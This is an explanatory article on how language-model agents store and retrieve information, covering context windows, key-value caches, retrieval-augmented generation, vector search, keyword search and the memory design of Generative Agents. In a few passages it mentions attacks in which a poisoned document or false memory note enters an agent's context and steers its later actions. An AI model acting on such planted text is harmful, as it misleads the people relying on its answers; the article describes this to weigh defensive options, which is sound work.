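# Memory and retrieval in language model agents, and the safety options of limiting them

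## What a language model can and cannot remember

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to compute how likely each possible continuation is. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act over many steps towards a goal someone has given it, for instance by running programs, searching the web or editing files. Chatbots and agents often appear to remember because the software around the model keeps earlier text and gives it to the model again. This is how a chatbot can refer back to a remark its user made ten minutes earlier, and how a coding agent may start work on Tuesday with an account of the fix that failed on Monday.

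This arrangement matters for AI safety because a company can change it without changing the model. The company can run an agent that carries nothing over between sessions, so that a false instruction planted last month has one less way to affect what the agent does today. It can also block the agent's access to certain documents or whole fields of knowledge. Both measures remove something useful, and both can fail. Judging them requires a fairly exact understanding of where the system stores information and how that information reaches the model.

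### Why a chat seems continuous

A deployed model is stateless, meaning it keeps no information from one call to the next. Its weights freeze when training ends, as Pocock explains in *Stateless*, so a user's later corrections don't change them. A conversation that seems continuous to the user is a series of separate calls. The software that makes these calls, called the harness, stores the transcript and sends all of it each time, with the newest message at the end. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and shows developers how to append each reply to a list before sending the next message.

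Developers measure this text in tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a single character or a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* prints real token counts for the first two turns of a small chat. The user greets the model, and the greeting comes to 12 tokens (the count presumably includes some formatting, since the message has two words). The reply takes 6. The user then asks for a description of language models. The harness sends the greeting, the reply and the new question together, 30 tokens in all, and the model answers with 309. Suppose that the user now asks a follow-up question of 11 tokens and gets an answer of 100. The third call has to carry everything before it:

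| Turn | New text from the user | Text sent to the model | Reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 309 |
| 3 (supposed) | 11 | 350 | 100 |
| Total | 35 | 392 | 415 |

The user has written 35 tokens, and the model has taken in 392. The gap widens quickly. If the user writes 100 tokens and the model writes 400 in each of 100 turns, the transcript ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the inputs to the 100 calls total 2,485,000 tokens.

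Some developers now offer to store the transcript on their own servers. A program that uses OpenAI's interface can send the new message with a reference to the previous response, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature. This saves the program some bookkeeping, but the model is still stateless because the server fetches the old text and includes it in the model's input again. OpenAI therefore bills for all the earlier input tokens at each turn.

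The model also has no independent record to check the transcript against. Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier replies in a conversation themselves instead of using ones from its model, Claude. Whoever assembles the text therefore decides what the model appears to have said and heard.

### How much fits, and what it costs

A model's context is the text it is given in one call. It includes the conversation, the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the results those tools return. Much of it is there before the user types anything. In Anthropic's illustrative session with its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness first loads about 4,200 tokens of instructions, 680 of notes from earlier sessions, and 280 about the computer it is running on.

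The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call, including its reply. The largest developers offer windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million for its recent models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of its flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000. Google gives an input limit of 1,048,576 for the Gemini 3 family, the generation before its current Gemini 4. Google estimates that a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words, somewhat more than *War and Peace*. An agent that reads source code and program output all day can still fill that. Anthropic's interface returns an error when the input alone exceeds the window, so before that happens the harness has to drop the oldest turns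 or use compaction, which replaces a long stretch of context with a summary.

Even a text that fits in the window can take a lot of computation, because the model relates words to one another through an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all the tokens before it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into its representation of the token. The first token needs one comparison, the second two, and so on, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion, a million times as many, for a million tokens. The model repeats this operation many times across its layers.

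A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to everything before it. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every step, the server stores them in its processors' working memory. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the text. Suppose a model has 64 layers, and each layer saves 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number. Each token then takes up 262,144 bytes. A context of 100,000 tokens needs about 26 gigabytes, and one of 360,000 needs about 94, which is more than the entire memory of a common 80-gigabyte processor, even without counting the model's weights. Engineers can shrink the cache, but a longer context still needs a larger cache.

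Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the computing resources that ten memory systems use. They fit their larger models on a single 80-gigabyte processor by storing the weights at reduced precision, which left enough room for the cache. They treat sending the full history as the natural baseline, but object that it outgrows any fixed window, that the computation needed to read it grows with the square of its length, and that models recall facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near either end. Anthropic concedes the last point about its own products, saying that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect developers call context rot.

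If a call begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the keys and values cached for that text and charge less for it. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI charges $10 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles both rates for the whole request once its input passes 272,000 tokens. A single call to GPT-6 Astra with 900,000 uncached tokens would therefore cost $18 for input alone. Cached text still takes up room in the context window. The saving also tends not to last from one session to the next, as Omri and colleagues point out, because servers clear old caches to make room for other users. An agent that resumes a job a week later therefore needs its information stored outside the key-value cache.

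### Weights, context and external stores

Information can sit in three places. The first is the weights, which hold what the model learned in training. This parametric knowledge is available in every call without taking up context, but it ends at a cutoff date. For GPT-6 Astra the date is 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its four current models. These dates are less exact than they look. Anthropic once published two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ran to July 2025 but whose knowledge was most extensive and reliable only up to January of that year. Parametric knowledge also has no index, so nobody can look up a given fact in the weights, see who supplied it and delete it.

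The second place is the context, where the model can use text it never saw in training for as long as the harness keeps sending it. The third is an external store, such as a folder of notes, a database, a company's document archive or the web. Material in a store affects the model only after a program copies it into the context. Retrieval is the task of finding the right passage to copy, often with a database that searches by similarity of meaning. Omri and colleagues describe a progression from early systems that relied on the weights alone, to systems with fixed collections of documents attached by developers, to current agents that add to and rewrite their own stores as they work.

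People who build agents usually describe memory in terms taken from psychology. Short-term or working memory is the context. Long-term memory is whatever an external store preserves between sessions, though some writers also count the weights. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, divides long-term memory into three kinds. Episodic memory records particular events, such as the three days on which a user corrected a date's format. Semantic memory holds the general fact drawn from those events, that this user wants the day before the month. Procedural memory consists of skills the agent can run again. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine that has worked as program code. Du adds that the step from episode to general fact rarely happens by itself. Either a developer writes a rule for it or a model periodically summarises the records, and Du considers both methods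 fragile.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division into short-term and long-term memory is too coarse to describe current systems. In the paper's formal account, an agent has a single memory, which may be a text file, a database or some mixture, and the two kinds "emerge" from the way the agent uses it. For example, if an agent logs the result of a failed test and consults the log ten minutes later, the log serves as short-term memory. If the harness loads the same file, unchanged, at the start of next week's task, it serves as long-term memory. How often systems consult memory also varies widely, from once at the start of a task to every step. Hu and colleagues prefer to sort memories by purpose: facts about users and surroundings, experience that improves later problem-solving, and the working material of the current task.

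Their argument implies that anyone who wants to deny an agent long-term memory may have no separate part to remove. An agent that edits a code repository leaves comments and files there, and it can read them in its next session even if nobody has labelled the repository a memory. A rule limiting memory therefore has to specify what survives the end of a session and what the agent may open in the next one. The old distinction between short-term and long-term memory is still useful for writing such a rule, provided the line is drawn between sessions.

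### Write, manage, read

However they divide the kinds of memory, designers end up building much the same cycle. Du writes it as two equations, one for choosing an action and one for updating the memory:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here *t* numbers the steps. For example, when a user reports a crash to a debugging assistant, the report is the input *x*. The reading function *R* searches the memory *M* and finds a relevant note, which says that Friday's attempted fix broke the build. The model, π, receives the report, the note and its current goal *g*, and chooses an action *a*, in this case a different fix. The test results are the feedback *o*, perhaps with a score *r*. The function *U* then updates the memory by writing a new note. In a well-designed system, it also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes outdated notes. Hu and colleagues call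 these memory operations formation, evolution and retrieval.

The designer also has to decide what controls these operations. The harness can follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns or deleting records after a set number of days. These rules are predictable but take no account of what the records contain. Alternatively, the harness can offer reading and writing as tools and let the model choose when to use them, so the quality of the memory depends on the model's judgement. In some recent systems, developers train the model to make those choices well.

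The agent's actions determine what enters its memory, and its memory influences its later actions. Du warns that one bad write can therefore pollute the store for many steps. If the debugging assistant wrongly notes that a set of tests is broken, it may stop running them and so never see the result that would have corrected the note. An attacker can exploit this by getting a false note into the store.

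The two safety options act at different points of this cycle. Denying persistent memory limits what an agent carries forward, so *M* starts each session empty. Limiting knowledge restricts what the agent can reach. The most direct way is to narrow what *R* may return, for instance to documents that the person asking has permission to read, but a developer can also limit what the model learns in training. Knowledge is far harder to limit in the model's weights than in an external store. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares forms of memory and rates external stores strongest for tracing where an item came from, controlling who may see it and logging its deletion. It rates memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion, and removing a fact from it may require editing the weights or retraining the model.

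## A document assistant with a vector database

Suppose a small factory wants a chatbot that answers workers' questions from the manuals of three machines: a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. A language model is unlikely to have learned such details reliably in training, so the harness has to find the right pages and put them in the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested assistants of this kind on manuals for these three types of machine. In their example, a worker asks what happens when a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop although its safety limit is 200.

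### From the question to a cited answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. A program extracts the text of the manuals and splits it into passages, often of a few hundred words. It runs each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A vector database stores each embedding along with the passage, its title and its page number. The three manuals total nearly 250,000 tokens, and Hamilton and colleagues used an embedding model that costs $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding everything costs about half a cent.

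When the worker sends the question, the same model embeds it, and the database returns the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps 50 of them. The company can choose to exclude documents the worker may not read. A second model, the reranker, then puts the passages in a better order. The embedding model compressed each passage without access to the question, but the reranker processes the two together, so it can detect that a promising passage about stopping times is about the lathe. It needs a separate computation for each pair of question and passage, so it is too slow for a large collection but fast enough for 50 passages.

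The harness keeps the best few passages and builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the labeled passages, and the question. In the factory tests the prompt averaged about 8,400 tokens, roughly 3% of the length of the manuals. The instructions typically tell the model to answer from the passages and to put a passage's label after each claim it supports, and the software turns the labels into links. It is sensible for the worker to open the linked page and check the claim, because the model generates the labels in the same way as the rest of its answer, and a real page number doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim. The page may also be deliberately misleading, since anyone who can add a poisoned document to the collection can get its text into the prompt.

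### Cosine similarity

"Closest" usually refers to cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows from a common origin and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For a query *q* and a passage *d*:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The denominator contains the lengths of the arrows, each the square root of the sum of the arrow's squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the worker's question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

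| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopping times of the robot arm | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Stopping the lathe | (4, 4, −2) | 8 + 4 − 4 = 8 | 6 | 8/18 ≈ 0.44 |
| Warranty terms | (−2, 2, 1) | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 3 | 0 |

The robot and lathe passages have the same dot product, but the lathe passage reaches that score because its vector is longer. Dividing by the length corrects for this. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so the dot product equals the cosine.

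### Finding neighbours with HNSW

Three manuals contain so few passages that a program can compare the question with all of them. Doing this for a large firm's archive can take too long, because the time grows in proportion to the number of passages. In *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, Malkov and Yashunin (2016) compared a query with each of a million lists of 128 numbers, and one search took 94 milliseconds. That is fast enough for one user and a million passages, but too slow for thousands of users and a billion passages. Their alternative, the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), is now a common index in vector databases. It finds most of the true nearest neighbours while computing only a small fraction of the distances.

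An HNSW index links each embedding to a limited number of others near it, rather as roads link neighbouring towns, and it stacks several such networks in layers. The bottom layer holds every embedding. A random draw decides how far up each one also appears, and the odds fall steeply. If the index gives each new embedding 16 links, the recommended setting lets one in 16 through to each higher layer. Of a million passages, about 62,500 then appear in the second layer, 3,900 in the third, 240 in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. Links in the sparse upper layers cover long distances and those at the bottom short ones. A search goes as follows:

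1. It starts from a fixed embedding in the top layer, computes the distance from the query to each of that embedding's neighbours, and moves to the nearest.
2. It repeats this until no neighbour is nearer to the query than the current position. Then it drops to the same embedding in the layer below, which has more neighbours and shorter links, and carries on.
3. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best embeddings found so far, up to a maximum number called *ef*. It repeatedly takes the nearest candidate whose neighbours it hasn't yet examined, and adds any neighbour that beats the worst entry on the list.
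4. It stops when the nearest remaining candidate is farther from the query than the worst entry on the list, and returns the top ten, or however many the harness requested.

The search can miss a passage if no chain of links leads there through ever closer neighbours. To reduce that risk, the index spreads each embedding's links in different directions instead of linking it only to one tight cluster. Engineers measure the remaining misses by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search returns, so finding nine out of ten is a recall of 0.9. A larger *ef* makes the search explore more widely, which raises recall but takes longer. More links per embedding also help with long embeddings, but they take up roughly 60 to 450 bytes of memory per embedding. Building the index involves a similar trade-off. On 200 million items, Malkov and Yashunin built a rough index in 42 minutes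 and a more careful one in 5.6 hours.

They argue that search time grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, because the number of layers grows at that rate and the expected number of steps within each layer stays constant. But the proof assumes ideal links, which a real index only approximates. Their measurements supported the claim for vectors of four and eight numbers, and they concede that the high-dimensional case needs further analysis. If the index misses the one passage that matters, the model answers from the others, and the assistant's user gets no sign that anything was missed.

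### The jointly trained design of 2020

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words and indexed the embeddings with HNSW. Unlike most builders of assistants today, they trained the part that searched and the part that wrote as a single system. It assigned a probability to an answer *y*, given a question *x*, by summing over the retrieved passages *z*:

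P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × Π P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

P(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and it rises with the dot product of the two embeddings. The product after it is the probability that the generator writes the answer, token by token, given that passage. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and a second a weight of 0.3, and the generator would write the right answer with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The total probability of the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

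Training adjusted the system to raise this number for known right answers. If a passage helped the generator, its weight went up, even though nobody had labelled it as the passage to find. The retriever's initial version, however, came from a project that did use such labels. Training changed only the generator and the part that embeds questions. The passage embeddings stayed fixed because repeatedly recomputing all 21 million would have taken a lot of computation.

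A variant called RAG-Token sums over passages separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several documents. For example, suppose an answer has two tokens and there are two equally weighted passages. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The answer's probability is 0.09 when summing over whole answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when summing token by token.

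The main result came from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Lewis and colleagues' system gave exactly the expected answer to 44.5% of them. T5-11B, which had no access to documents, scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion weights and the retrieval system's generator had only 400 million. Limiting an assistant's documents may not fully limit what it can answer, because the retrieval system still got 11.8% of questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, drawing on what it had learned in training.

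Developers today mostly connect parts that others have trained. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as a ready-made embedding model, an index and an optional reranker. The harness pastes all the chosen passages into one prompt, and the language model combines them itself, so no formula sums over them. A company can replace the language model or add a manual without training anything, though a new embedding model requires re-embedding the whole collection. Without joint training, however, the retriever doesn't improve when bad passages lead to a wrong answer.

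### How a search goes wrong

Some errors come from how a document is split into passages. One passage may end with the rule that the arm must stop within the set limit, and the next begin with "This does not apply in manual mode". The exception mentions neither the arm nor stopping, so a question about stopping will probably not retrieve it. To reduce these errors, engineers let neighbouring passages overlap, or split at headings instead of at a fixed length. Longer passages keep more of the surrounding text, but they use more context and combine several subjects in one embedding. Text extraction also loses information. Hamilton and colleagues point out that diagrams, warning icons and connector layouts carry much of the safety information in machine manuals, and a text index may contain none of it.

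The question about the slow robot is hard for a different reason. The answer depends on how the limit is defined, how the robot stops, and how its control system interprets a breach. A single search may return five passages that define the limit and none about the control system, and the model may then write a fluent answer from incomplete evidence.

Negation causes trouble because an embedding tends to capture a text's subject better than its logic. A search for "Which faults do not need a supervisor's reset?" may return a passage listing the faults that do, since the subject is nearly the same. Exact names also cause trouble. Fault codes E-417 and E-471 appear in almost identical sentences, so their passages get almost identical embeddings, and the worker who typed one code may receive instructions for the other. A reranker or the language model can often correct these errors, but only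 if the right passage is among those retrieved.

### What an embedding of a given size can represent

Better embedding models may reduce these errors. But *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that, however a model is trained, embeddings of *d* numbers, or dimensions, can produce only a limited number of different sets of results.

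Take *n* documents and suppose that users may ask for any *k* of them. There are C(n, k) such sets, the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and each set needs a query embedding that scores its documents above all the rest. Suppose also that all embeddings have length 1 and that the right documents must win by a clear gap, written 2γ. Now compare the queries for two different sets. Some document *i* belongs only to one set and some document *j* only to the other. One query has to score *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the other has to score *j* above *i* by as much, which is possible only if the two queries lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ drawn around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls:

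C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models, retrieving every possible pair from a million documents requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Embeddings for web-scale search mostly have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The number of dimensions required depends heavily on the gap γ. If the right documents may outscore the others by any amount, however small, then about 2*k* dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of *k* from any number of documents, but only on a computer with unlimited numerical precision.

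The formula gives a minimum, and real needs are higher. To find the best case, Weller and colleagues used no text and had an optimiser adjust the embeddings directly as it tried to give every pair of documents a query that retrieved it. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents. With 45 dimensions, the optimiser failed at 626 documents. A curve fitted to these results predicts failure at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, though this is a long extrapolation from data that stop at 45 dimensions.

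The paper also introduces LIMIT, a test for actual embedding models. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes X?". Each question has two right answers, both drawn from the same 46 profiles. Those profiles form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. An easier version contains only those 46 profiles. The table shows the share of right answers that several systems found, with BM25, a keyword search method, for comparison.

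| System | Dimensions | Within the first 100 of 50,000 profiles | Within the first 2 of 46 profiles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| BM25 | – | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Unfamiliar material doesn't explain the low scores, because further training on similar questions barely helped another embedding model. That model scored almost perfectly after training on the test questions themselves.

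The theorem doesn't explain these scores, because the models had more than enough dimensions. The formula requires only 3 dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents, and the optimiser succeeded with 12. Models with thousands of dimensions still failed, and Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the models' design. The experiment shows that strong embedding models of 2025 could fail on trivially simple questions when the right answers paired documents in arbitrary ways. Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal this weakness. Of the six embedding models the team compared, Qwen3 had the highest score on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, and the second lowest on LIMIT.

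How much this matters to the factory depends on what its workers ask. Most questions about a robot are answered in passages about that robot, which already have vectors that are close together, and LIMIT contains far more overlapping combinations than ordinary test sets do. The theorem also doesn't cover users who can tolerate a few missing documents. But nobody can predict which combinations a given model will miss, and search agents already issue queries with five or more conditions. Even a simple request such as "novels from 1849 or by George Sand" joins books that have little else in common.

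### Keywords, hybrid search and repeated search

BM25 dates from the 1990s and uses no neural network. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the query:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b|d|/L))

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query, and *f* is the number of times each occurs in the passage. The passage has |d| words and the average passage has *L*, so the fraction in the denominator keeps long passages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The constants *k*₁ and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If *n* of *N* passages contain the word, a common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). In a collection of 10,000 passages, "robot" might occur in 2,000 and have a weight of 1.6, while a fault code that occurs in 3 has a weight of 8.0. Repeating a word soon adds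 little to the score, since ten occurrences in a passage of average length count for slightly less than twice as much as one.

Matching exact words works well for fault codes and part numbers, and for LIMIT, where the question and profile use the same word. It works poorly when they use synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below those of most of the embedding models. Qwen3's score fell by about 39%.

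Many systems therefore use hybrid search, which runs both kinds of search and merges the results. Because the two kinds of score have different scales, reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's position. A passage gets 1/(60 + rank) from each list, where 60 is the usual constant. One that comes first by keywords and eighth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311, so it ranks below one that comes third in both, which gets 2/63 = 0.0317. Keyword and embedding searches tend to miss different passages, so the merged list usually contains more of what the model needs. A reranker can then reorder the list. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions from the small version of their test, and it answered every question correctly. The full test is too long for the model to read at once, at about 100 tokens a profile and 5 million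 tokens in total, so a search that takes less compute has to narrow down the profiles first.

An agent can also search more than once. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes a simple loop in which the agent lists the files in a folder, writes a search command, reads the output, and either updates its answer, tries another command or stops. The instructions in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tell an agent to run several keyword searches at once, consider what is still missing after each round, and search again. For the slow robot, the agent might look up the stopping limit, learn from that passage the control system's term for a breach, and search for that term next. One embedding therefore doesn't have to represent the whole question. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search this way and got the best results on five of eight question-answering benchmarks, with the clearest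 gains on questions that need several documents. However, each round requires another call to the model, with everything found so far in its context.

Sen and colleagues compared such agents on 116 questions about long records of past conversations. The agents searched either by embedding or with grep, a program that finds every line matching a pattern. When search results went directly into the context, grep did better with every combination of model and harness, by 1.7 to more than 23 percentage points. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of questions correctly in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the harness saved results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search did better in five of ten combinations, and GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

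This is weaker evidence for grep than the title suggests. Chronos began every run by giving the agent 15 results from an embedding search, so its grep runs combined grep with embedding search. People who ask about a past conversation may well reuse its words, whereas a new employee often doesn't know the manual's name for the item on the bench.

### Retrieval against the whole collection

With context windows of a million tokens, a company could also skip the search and put all its manuals in every prompt. Hamilton and colleagues compared this method with embedding search and keyword search. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered 162 questions with each of the three methods. The questions had expert-approved answers, and GPT-5 Pro judged the 972 responses.

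| | All manuals in the prompt | Embedding search | Keyword search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Average time to a full answer | 4.7 s | 5.4 s | 5.1 s |

Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the full manuals and 65.4% with embedding search. In 52 cases the answer was correct only with the full manuals, and in 27 only with the search, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). The differences in time were not statistically significant.

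Using the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question as embedding search. The extra cost was about 11 cents per question, and it brought 7.7 more correct answers per hundred questions, or about $1.50 for each additional correct answer. A factory may be willing to pay that for a question about an emergency stop but not for one about spare parts. Caching could narrow the gap. The figures match the full list price for input tokens, but the manuals came in the same order every time, so later questions could qualify for a caching discount. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they do for GPT-6 Astra, a question to GPT-5.4 mini would cost about 2 cents instead of 19, compared with 0.7 cents with embedding search. This assumes a steady stream of questions, since caches expire.

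Neither method was good enough for a safety tool used without supervision. The judge counted at least a quarter of the answers as wrong, including some that correctly said the manuals didn't contain the information. Both models were small and cheap. The search methods were simple, with a single round of retrieval and no merging of keyword and embedding results, so the study doesn't show how a hybrid system or a searching agent would compare.

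Evidence on larger contexts is mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about documents and found that scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points as the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Scores fell most on questions that required combining several documents, and a single search also tends to fail on those questions. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports perfect scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash at 800,000 to a million tokens, while the older GPT-4.1 made errors. But it used only 16 cases at each length, and each required finding a single fact hidden in the text. The newest models may well be able to find one sentence in a million tokens, but these results don't show that they can reconcile ten sentences scattered across a context of that length.

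Hamilton and colleagues recommend using search by default and loading the full manuals only when a question seems to need several passages or the search returns nothing convincing. That works for three manuals, but a large company's archive exceeds any context window, so a program still has to choose what to include. Search also helps with security because it lets the company leave out documents that the person asking isn't allowed to read, and it keeps a poisoned document out of most prompts. An assistant that loads the whole collection gives the model every document for every question.

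## Generative Agents and MemGPT, which write and search their own memories

The factory's assistant searches manuals that people wrote. An agent that works or chats for weeks also produces its own growing record, and either the harness or the model has to determine what to keep and when to retrieve it. Two designs from 2023 set the pattern for many later systems. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) logged everything its agents perceived and used a formula to pick what to recall. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) let the model itself move text in and out of its context.

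### The memory stream

Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the game The Sims, and put 25 agents in it. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 and started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. Its memory stream was a list of plain sentences, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", each stored with the times it was created and last retrieved. The stream soon outgrew the context window, and summarising all of it gave poor results. When Isabella, who works in a café, was asked what she was passionate about, the full summary produced a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness. When the harness retrieved selected memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

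To make the selection, the harness scored every memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and of the current situation. The harness rescales each component so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1, sums the three with equal weight, and adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full.

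Suppose Isabella is working out what the café needs for the party and has only three memories. Each cell gives the original value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning the party with Maria | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.50 |
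| Hearing about a friend's break-up | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 10 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without rescaling, recency would hardly affect the ranking over a two-day simulation, because the recency score takes nearly six days to halve. Rescaling stretches even a small difference to the full range, so a memory's score depends on what else is in the stream. Recency is also measured from the last retrieval, so a memory that the agent keeps using stays near the top however old it is, even if it is wrong.

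According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this score. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same kind of importance ratings and weighted retrieval for agents that host and attend events. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, keeps recency and importance but also matches memories by keyword, place and time.

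### Reflection, and the effect of removing it

Agents that relied on observations alone made shallow choices. When the researchers asked a student agent called Klaus who he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness gave the model the 100 latest records and asked for three questions that those records could answer. It retrieved memories for each question, then asked the model for five insights, each citing its supporting records by number. The harness added these insights to the stream as new memories, with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in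 research.

Reflection also makes an agent's memory harder to correct. If an operator deletes a false observation, the conclusions the agent drew from it stay in the stream until someone uses the pointers to find and delete them too.

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents with parts of the memory switched off to measure what each part contributed. They also had a crowdworker study each agent's life and answer in its place. A hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players.

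| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---:|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Based on the ratings and TrueSkill's default settings, an evaluator would prefer the full memory to none about 93% of the time, and to a memory without reflections about 69% of the time. The ablated agents' answers drew on a life simulated with the full system, so the test probably understates how much worse agents would do without memory from the start.

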